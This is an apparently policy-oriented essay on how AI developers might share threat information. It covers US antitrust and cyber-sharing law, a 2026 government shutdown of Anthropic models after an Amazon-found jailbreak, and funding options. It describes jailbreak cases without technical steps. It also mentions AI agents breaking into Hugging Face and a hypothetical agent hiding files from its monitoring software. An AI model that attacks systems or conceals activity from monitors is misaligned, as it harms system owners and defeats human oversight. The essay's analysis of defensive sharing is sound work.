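Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, competitors do not violate antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack. Courts must also dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. Unlike the 2014 policy statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, these protections apply to lawsuits by private plaintiffs. At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing *In Defense of Defensive Measures* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell said the Act gave companies the confidence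 to share information even with their competitors.

The exemption does not allow companies to fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts. It also does not allow them to exchange price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In the fake dating profile case, for example, Anthropic could share the studio's web addresses and instructions under the law if they qualified as indicators. But it would have to remove what the apps' users had told the AI personas about their illnesses.

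The law has many supporters, but there is little hard evidence of its effect. At the same hearing, Representative Andrew Garbarino mentioned one large organisation that had already shared 84 formal reports that year, some of which reached thousands of partners. He did not say how many it would have shared without the law. ISACs had already been operating for 16 years when Congress passed the law.

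*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, blames legal disincentives for failures to warn the government about threats. It gives an example from May 2000, when a financial industry sharing body learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus went on to cause billions of dollars in damage. The paper gives no evidence that legal concerns caused this failure.

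### Does the law cover threats to AI?

A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify such things as hostile probing of a computer system, a security vulnerability, a way to defeat a security control, or the harm an incident caused. The definition also includes other features of a "cybersecurity threat" if no other law forbids disclosing them.

A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. An action that only violates a consumer service's terms does not count.

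| What a developer wants to share | Does the 2015 law protect it? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's internet address | Clearly yes | It helps identify an attack on a computer system |
| A jailbreak | Doubtful | Whether the safeguard it defeats counts as a security control |
| A distillation campaign run through paid accounts | Doubtful | Whether the copier did more than break the terms of service |
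| A finding that a model has a dangerous capability | Mostly no | A capability is not an attack or a weakness in a system |

Sharing something outside the definition may still be legal, but the developer has to rely on the rule of reason, without the special exemption, and check privacy law separately.

#### Jailbreaks

The definition covers "a method of defeating a security control", which may not include every jailbreak. The law describes security controls as measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system or its information, and many of an AI model's safeguards have a different purpose.

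The law probably covers a jailbreak that gets an AI agent to forward a customer's private email to a stranger, because it defeats a control that protected confidential information. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent could be far more dangerous, but the law might not cover it, because nobody has stolen data or damaged the developer's computers. A lawyer could argue that it harms the integrity of the system by making the model do something its developer forbade, but a court might not accept that.

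A jailbreak for writing malware falls in between. It may not harm the developer's own system, but the malware will probably harm someone else's. The developer could share any resulting malware as an ordinary indicator, but it would still be unclear whether the text of the jailbreak counts as one.

#### Distillation

Distillation is harder to fit into the definition when the copier pays for its account. The model answers the questions as it would for any customer, and the developer objects to what the customer does with the answers. If the customer signed up under its own name, the copying looks a lot like a breach of contract.

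The large campaigns that Anthropic described involved more than violating terms of service, because the copiers used thousands of fraudulent accounts and kept coming back after bans. This makes it easier to argue that they had no authority to use the system at all. Stolen access keys would strengthen that argument. The exclusion for terms-of-service violations also mentions only consumer services, so it may not apply to business contracts.

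Developers would still have to be careful about what they sent. A list of accounts that took part in one campaign is probably acceptable, but a list of everyone who used the same reseller looks more like a customer list and may include innocent companies.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance thinks one could make a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would "absolutely" update them to include distillation, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). CNAS, in the article Daniel helped write, suggests naming signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated attempts to extract a model's abilities. It also notes that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on the law, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI.

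OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already exchanging information about distillation in April 2026, despite the legal uncertainty. But an August article in Just Security uses distillation as a case study of how antitrust fears deter useful cooperation, and describes the industry's response as uncoordinated. In June, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum had asked Congress for clearer guidance on the subject. Antitrust fears therefore seem to have limited the sharing without stopping it.

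#### Dangerous capabilities

A test result showing that a model can break into networks is generally not an indicator, because the model has not yet attacked one. If the model found a specific flaw in widely used software during the test, the developer could share that flaw under the law. A description of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would probably also qualify as an indicator, because it concerns an actual intrusion.

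Capability findings come closest to the kind of information that raises antitrust concerns. A test score for an unreleased model shows rivals how far the sender's research has progressed, and a release date would reveal its competitive plans. A developer could reduce the legal risk by sharing the test and a broad description of the danger while leaving out the model's schedule, price and training methods. Waiting until the model's release could also reduce the risk, but it would give other developers less time to prepare.

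### Lapses and short extensions

The 2015 law originally ran until 30 September 2025. Congress let it lapse for just over six weeks before extending it to 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days, until an extension signed on 3 February renewed it through September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that another short-term measure would move the end date to 11 December.

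The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants to add an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to past work on online content by CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, which shares an acronym with the law. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law, according to Roll Call. Paul has also tried to remove the law's liability protections, according to CNAS.

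Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the law through fiscal year 2035. One would make no other changes, while the other would also retroactively protect companies for information they shared during the first lapse. A House committee unanimously approved Garbarino's bill for a similar extension, which would also make some changes to the law, but the full House had not voted on it by October.

Business groups tried again on 1 November 2026, when thirty-five of them, led by the Business Roundtable, asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI had shortened the time between discovering a software flaw and using it in an attack, so defenders had to share faster. Industries including banks and utilities wanted protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta,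 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House version of the defence bill included the renewal, but the Senate version did not. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also wanted a straightforward extension.

Daniel would prefer to renew the current text for a medium term, which would give Congress time to update it for AI. Renewing it unchanged for ten years would end the uncertainty about expiry, but could leave the doubts about jailbreaks and distillation unresolved until 2035.

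#### Did the lapses reduce sharing?

According to CNAS, one congressional staffer predicted that the flow of cyber threat information might fall by 80 to 90% if the law expired. There is no public sign of a drop near that size. In October 2026, about a year after the first lapse, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

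On the first day of the 2025 lapse, NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) described the E-ISAC's sharing as "business as usual" because the centre was a private body. It acknowledged that the law had given utilities important protections when they shared with the government. The statement shows that the E-ISAC stayed open, but it came too early to show whether utilities sent fewer reports.

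These accounts are reassuring about bodies that already have contracts, rules and habits of sharing. Government alerts declined over the year, but Daniel attributed this to cuts in staff and money. But even the longer lapse lasted only a few weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the law soon. A permanent lapse could have a larger effect, especially on AI developers, whose arrangements are newer and whose lawyers have less experience to draw on.

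### Sharing in Europe

The US exemption offers no protection under European law. The European Union also bans anticompetitive exchanges between rivals, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Technical warnings are unlikely to cause trouble there either, but Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's antitrust chief has some faith in competition to reduce AI risk. Data protection may be the bigger practical problem. Account names, email addresses and many internet addresses count as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a developer needs a legal basis to share them and must send no more than necessary. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason, which should help with sharing an attacker's internet address but helps less with a jailbreak that threatens no network. Turning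 email addresses into codes does not avoid the problem if the recipient can match the codes to its own customers. A developer sending European users' data to an American rival must also follow the rules on transfers abroad.

### A safe harbour for AI?

Several proposals would give AI developers more certainty, but they differ greatly in what they would allow. A bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). By mid-September 2026, senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

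That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much broader request, asking that rivals be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of AI development. Such an agreement would restrict what all of them do, while a warning about a jailbreak leaves each company free to decide how to respond. But the two requests reached Washington within a few months of each other, and officials' hostility to the broader one could easily affect the narrower one.

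FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that the regulations would keep new competitors out, and stressed that he was giving his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later described the administration as calling the companies' request "moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a "ruse".

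Their suspicion is reasonable. Suppose the leading developers used a safety exemption to agree that every new model must pass a test that takes three months and costs $20 million. The test might catch some dangerous models. But it would also give each developer a three-month break from its rivals' new releases, and start-ups might not be able to afford it.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978, in a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court would not accept that competition itself was too dangerous. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one expert cited the case and warned against letting agencies trade competition for other benefits. Another pointed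 to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. They were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities, so they might object less to an exemption for technical warnings. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

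The obvious form of guidance would be a business review letter from the Justice Department, but Just Security notes that these often take months, which is too slow in an emergency. The Frontier Model Forum could avoid this delay by requesting one letter about its whole sharing arrangement well before an emergency, as EPRI did. The Forum would have to describe the arrangement in some detail, and the department normally publishes both the request and its reply. The letter also would not prevent private lawsuits.

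Congress could provide that protection by adding jailbreaks and distillation to the 2015 law's definition. This would be less open to abuse than a general exemption for AI safety, because the law already bars companies from using it for price fixing, boycotts or exchanging competitive plans. Capability findings would be harder to add, because Congress would have to distinguish a warning about what a model can do from news about a rival's next product.

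## What part should government play, and who should pay?

Only government can give AI developers more legal cover, which it could do by changing the 2015 sharing law. It can also pass on classified warnings and bring together companies that would not invite one another. But officials who hear about a developer's weaknesses can act against that developer, as Anthropic found in June 2026. It is probably safest for government to supply intelligence and legal protection, and for the developers to run and pay for the sharing body.

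### What government can offer

An AI developer can see what people do with its models, but often not who they work for or what they plan to do next. When Anthropic's filter stopped the grant application on the chikungunya virus, the company could tell that the work would take place at a military institute. An intelligence agency might have known whether that institute had a weapons programme.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that this kind of knowledge will otherwise stay behind "highly classified walls". Hersman is most concerned about biology, because attempts to misuse AI for biological weapons are rare, much of the relevant intelligence is very sensitive, and government and industry have no established channel for discussing it. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are common and fairly predictable, and defenders already have ways to share unclassified information about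 them.

The E-ISAC employs analysts with security clearances to handle secret information, and an AI centre would need them too. US clearances generally go only to citizens, and many of Anthropic's staff are foreign-born, so the engineer best placed to stop an attack may not be allowed to read the warning about it. A cleared analyst could still ask the engineer to look for a certain pattern of requests without explaining how the government learned of it.

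Government can also bring rival developers together. The Frontier Model Forum and the Nvidia-backed Open Secure AI Alliance have only two large companies in common, and neither is likely to persuade the other's members to join. An invitation from the White House is harder to turn down, but it helps less if a company thinks the White House is looking for a reason to punish it.

### The shutdown of June 2026

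Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

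One large company had found a weakness in another's model and privately warned it, which is what a sharing body is supposed to encourage. But on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that other developers' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

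Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened on Friday. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

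At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive covering two of its models. The directive barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

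The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, a figure from Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

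#### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its statement of 12 June. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day the government lifted the controls, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

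Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day.

Anthropic was judging what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, while officials were worried about what somebody else might get out of it next. They believed that Mythos was far better at hacking than other models, and told Axios that they did not consider the others national security threats. If Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos behind its safeguards, any hole in those safeguards might expose them. To settle the disagreement between Anthropic and the government, a jailbreak report has to show how far the technique extends to more dangerous requests, as well as list the model's answers.

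The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the government's decision. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, partly because Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. A developer on better terms with the administration might have been given a week to fix the jailbreak, but a developer's lawyers can't assume that good relations will last.

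### Would developers still share after June?

The government did not use Amazon's report against Amazon. The only known embarrassment for Amazon was a joke among its employees that the company had "snitched". Anthropic suffered instead, because the report was about its model.

A utility that worries about NERC can keep a break-in secret. An AI developer has less control, because anyone with an account can find a jailbreak in its model and tell the government, but it can avoid making such reports easier by not sharing the jailbreaks it knows about. If OpenAI sends a jailbreak that works on its own model to the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum, five more companies could mention it to the Treasury secretary. The Forum's members may use what they receive only for safety and security, but warning the government about a dangerous model arguably qualifies.

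Even a small risk of a shutdown could outweigh the benefits of sharing. In the invented example of two developers, each gained 3 from the other's report and lost 1 by sending its own, for a net gain of 2. Suppose a developer would lose 10,000 on the same scale if it were shut down, and sending a report adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of a shutdown. The expected loss is then 2, which cancels the net gain even if the developers do not compete at all.

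On the other hand, Anthropic responded to the shutdown by promising to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and to give them its threat intelligence reports before publication. Fear can evidently produce some kinds of sharing. But Anthropic will still decide which jailbreaks are significant, and it made these promises while trying to get its best product back and preparing to go public. A developer under such pressure might send more formal notices but say less about problems it doesn't yet understand.

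Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It could score quite high on the third, since the technique was little more than a request to fix some code.

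With a shared scale, both sides in June would have been arguing about the same questions, though they might still have disagreed on the answers. The score would be more convincing if someone other than the affected developer assigned it. Otherwise the government would have to trust a company that could lose its main product if the score were too high.

### Lawsuits and compulsory reports

State governments, as well as the federal government, might use a developer's report against it. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

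That allegation creates a problem for information sharing, because a good early warning describes what might go wrong. If OpenAI had warned its rivals about its agents' message board on 27 June, five other companies would have had a dated document showing that OpenAI knew about the behaviour two weeks before the attack.

The warning might not have made OpenAI's legal position much worse, since a court can usually order a company to hand over its internal records anyway. Judges may also think better of a company that warned others. But a cautious lawyer would probably advise against creating more evidence than necessary.

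Compulsory reporting laws raise a related difficulty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

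Suppose a developer discovers on Monday that one of its agents has been hiding files from the software that monitors it. Nobody yet knows whether this is a serious incident or harmless. A warning to the Forum that afternoon could help other developers check their own agents. But if the incident later turns out to be reportable, the warning will be evidence that the developer knew about it by Monday, and a regulator could argue that the reporting deadline ran from that day. The developer's lawyers may therefore want to settle the legal question before anyone sends the warning, and that could take days.

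These laws could also make sharing easier in some cases. Once a developer has told California about an incident, it has less reason to hide it from its rivals. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so a developer can be frank with the state without making the details public. The laws mainly discourage developers from sharing early signs of trouble, which they don't have to report but might later regret writing down.

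Utilities also face this problem, because compulsory reports fall outside the E-ISAC's protection. Their version is milder because they have one main set of rules for reporting attacks on the grid, written by NERC, while an AI developer has to consider several laws with different definitions and deadlines.

### Could AI developers copy the E-ISAC's wall?

NERC's Code of Conduct can bind both the E-ISAC's analysts and the enforcement staff because NERC employs them all. No single body would employ both an AI centre's analysts and the officials who could act against AI developers. The White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department all took part in the events of June, and California's attorney general and the European Commission answer to none of them. If CISA ran the centre and forbade its analysts to talk to other agencies, the Commerce Department could still learn about a jailbreak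 some other way and impose export controls.

A private centre such as the Forum has no enforcement staff, but it would still need protection from outsiders who demand its records and from members who pass on what they learn.

Only a law can do much about demands for records. When companies give indicators to the federal government, the 2015 sharing law already restricts federal and state authorities from using them to regulate those companies' lawful activities. Congress could extend this restriction to jailbreaks and reports about agents, and to material that stays inside a private centre. The protection should cover only the report, as the E-ISAC's code does, so that California's investigators could still use evidence of the same failure if they found it in a developer's own records. Congress could not bind the European Commission, so a developer with European customers would remain exposed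 there.

Members are harder to restrain. A stricter wall at a sharing centre would have made no difference in June, because Amazon found the jailbreak itself and its chief executive made the call. A centre could forbid members to tell the government about one another's weaknesses, but that would be a bad rule. If the jailbreak really had given anyone with an account access to Mythos's hacking capabilities, most people would have wanted Amazon to warn the government.

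A better rule would control how such a warning reaches the government. It could require a member to tell the affected developer first, as Amazon did, and then send the full technical report to an agreed office with the staff to test it. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If it had run those tests before the government acted, the argument on Friday could at least have started from shared facts. The rule would not bind the president or the cabinet, who could still act before the tests were finished.

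### What Washington has set up

Federal officials have announced several programs since 2025 that sound suited to this job, but none of those in operation gives frontier developers a regular way to warn one another about attacks on the developers themselves.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | What it shares or will share | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Undecided in February, with no public decision since | Threats involving AI | Infrastructure operators, AI companies and government |
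| Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse | Running since July | Flaws in software, and the fixes for them | AI developers, infrastructure operators and government |
| Early access to models | Ordered in June | Unreleased models and tests of their hacking skills | Individual developers and government |
| ANCHOR-CI | Set up by early July | Information and advice on protecting infrastructure | CISA and councils of government and industry representatives |
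| Super Intelligence Force | Announced in October | No regular exchange announced | Federal agencies, in contact with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups |

#### The AI-ISAC

The AI-ISAC would come closest, but it may never open. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described it to reporters as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options still open, according to Nextgov. Andersen knew of no timetable. The government does not appear to have announced a decision since.

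The delay came partly from a wish to avoid duplicating companies' existing work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need to set up "a separate, parallel group" later. The Frontier Model Forum was arguably such a group already, and the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed another in August.

#### The clearinghouse

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), which thought key questions about it remained open.

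Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse that coordinates scanning for software flaws, checks the flaws and decides which need fixing first. AI has made this job much bigger. Suppose Claude finds a flaw in scheduling software that 300 hospitals use. Somebody has to confirm that it is real, get it fixed and send the fix to the hospitals before attackers find the flaw too. Other companies may also be scanning the same software with their own models and flooding its two overworked maintainers with duplicate reports. Gold Eagle was already receiving reports from various industries when the White House announced it, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

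Claims Journal reported that developers of open models are also taking part, though the White House did not name them, so the clearinghouse reaches beyond the Forum's six members. But it covers flaws that AI finds in software, not attacks on the companies that make the AI. If someone used the hospital flaw to break into Anthropic, Gold Eagle could handle the flaw, but it would have no obvious place for information about the attacker's addresses, methods and interest in Claude's weights.

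A sharing body could still learn from Gold Eagle. Reports of software flaws are easy to share because the software's owner wants the flaw fixed and the company that finds it usually loses nothing by reporting it. Gold Eagle could therefore help companies and officials get used to working together before they try anything more sensitive.

#### Early access

The same executive order told officials to design a voluntary arrangement that would let developers give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The NSA's director would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability, and the government could share its assessments with developers. This would help officials learn about dangerous capabilities, but each developer would deal with the government separately.

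The order also says that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Less than two weeks later, one person familiar with the shutdown told Axios that the government had created "a de-facto licensing regime". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the export directive stood on "very shaky legal ground". Whether or not the directive is lawful, developers now know that a voluntary arrangement with the government does not rule out a compulsory order, even within the same month.

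#### CISA's councils and the task force

ANCHOR-CI, CISA's new advisory framework, lets officials and industry meet. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the framework has four types of council and is meant to expand information sharing. It replaces a 2006 framework that had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. Andersen said in advance that the replacement would allow groups on particular topics and give a voice to operators that had no clear place in the old one. AI developers might fit that description. But a council that meets to discuss policy is a poor way to circulate urgent details such as an attacker's IP address.

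In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The plans left out CISA, which has long worked with infrastructure operators on cybersecurity. CISA was still missing a month later, and experts warned that the task force could stumble without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

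On 12 November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Its members also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They announced no decision or new legal protection.

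### Who should run it?

There are three main proposals for a more permanent arrangement. Developers could run the body themselves, government could set up a centre that combines its own intelligence with the companies' reports, or government could designate AI as critical infrastructure and give the sector a lead agency.

The industry-run body already exists as the Forum, which is a great advantage, and its members can warn one another without having to decide what to share with the federal government. But the Forum can't supply classified intelligence, and the public has to trust six companies to share what matters.

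A federal fusion centre would bring analysts from government and industry together to combine what they know. Hersman argues for one and points to several research groups with similar ideas. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for example, wants the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". Such a centre might notice that a group one agency is watching has opened accounts with three AI companies. In June, Amazon's finding reached the Treasury secretary by chance, and Hersman compares what followed to a "pickup game" whose players made up the rules as they went. A fusion centre would have been an obvious place to send the report.

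The June export control order is also the best argument against putting the centre in government, since developers might fear that what they share there will lead to another order. Hersman accepts that trust is low but thinks more contact is the remedy, which may be right in the long run. In the meantime, developers would have to decide whether to describe their latest failures to officials of the administration that restricted Fable 5.

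In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, called for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Designation could bring free help after attacks, security software and tailored threat intelligence, according to Johnson in CyberScoop. It would also give AI developers an official point of contact. CISA already looks after eight sectors and has experience with problems that affect several at once.

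However, the group defines the sector very broadly, to include data centres, chips and the platforms that run AI models, as well as the models themselves. That breadth makes sense for protecting equipment, particularly after Iranian drones attacked Amazon's data centres. But a sharing body for the whole sector would include hundreds of companies with little need for a working jailbreak. Frontier developers would probably still want a closed group inside it, as the largest banks did.

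Designation might also bring new duties. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours once the final rules take effect, and industry groups have objected to the scope of the draft rules, according to Executive Gov. AI developers could then have another deadline to consider before they warned anyone. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted a turf war over which agency would lead. CISA's absence from the task force suggests that it might not be the lead agency.

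These designs can work together. The E-ISAC combines an industry-funded centre with a monitoring programme that draws on government intelligence. AI developers could keep the Forum as their private channel and let its staff send reports to a federal fusion centre with the companies' names removed. Government analysts could add what they knew and send back a warning. Officials might often guess which company was involved, so this would still depend on legal limits on how they could use the information.

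### Who should pay?

The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, shows the danger of relying on federal money. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs it, lost federal support for the work in 2025. For a time it covered the cost itself, at more than $1 million a month for over 19,000 organisations, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. That is only about $50 a month for each organisation, but the non-profit could not pay it indefinitely and introduced membership fees in June 2025.

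About a year later the centre passed 5,000 members under the new model, according to *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026). Membership appears to have fallen by almost three-quarters, though the earlier and later figures may not count the same thing. Twelve states paid for every eligible public body within their borders, and the Center for Internet Security estimates that this extended protection to nearly 28,000 organisations. Most of those are evidently not counted among the 5,000 members, perhaps because they have not signed up individually. The change probably did most harm to small towns and school districts in the other states, because these bodies had the least money for fees.

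Frontier developers, by contrast, could afford to stay in a similar center. If six of them split the E-ISAC's 2018 budget of $21.9 million equally, each would pay about $3.7 million a year. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in 2026, roughly 18,000 times that amount.

A federal grant would therefore give these companies money they don't need and make the centre dependent on the government. The government could withdraw the money during a dispute, much as it ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Even if it never did, members might wonder whether the centre's staff could refuse a request from the government while it paid their salaries. Executive Order 14409 asked officials to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software flaws. That is a better use of public money, because hospitals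 and small utilities can't easily pay for such tools.

A compulsory charge like the E-ISAC's would prevent any developer from leaving the others to pay. But Congress would have to decide who owed it. NERC can divide its costs according to how much electricity customers use, and AI has no equally obvious measure. A charge based on revenue might miss a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything, while one based on the computing power used in training would require someone to check the companies' figures. A public authority would also have to approve the budget, as FERC does for NERC, and this would bring the centre closer to the government that its members fear.

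Voluntary dues suit a small group of rich companies better than a compulsory charge would. They leave the centre dependent on its members' goodwill, and a developer that quarrelled with its rivals could stop paying and reporting. But a compulsory charge would secure only the money, not the reports. The E-ISAC is funded by such a charge, and its rate of voluntary reporting is still low.

Dues could keep out smaller developers unless they rose with a company's size, as FS-ISAC's do. A start-up might pay $20,000 while Google paid several million. The larger companies would subsidise a competitor, but they would also get its threat reports.

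Government should still pay for its own work, including the analysts who declassify warnings and the staff who test jailbreaks. If the developers paid those salaries, the public might reasonably doubt a finding that one of their models was safe.
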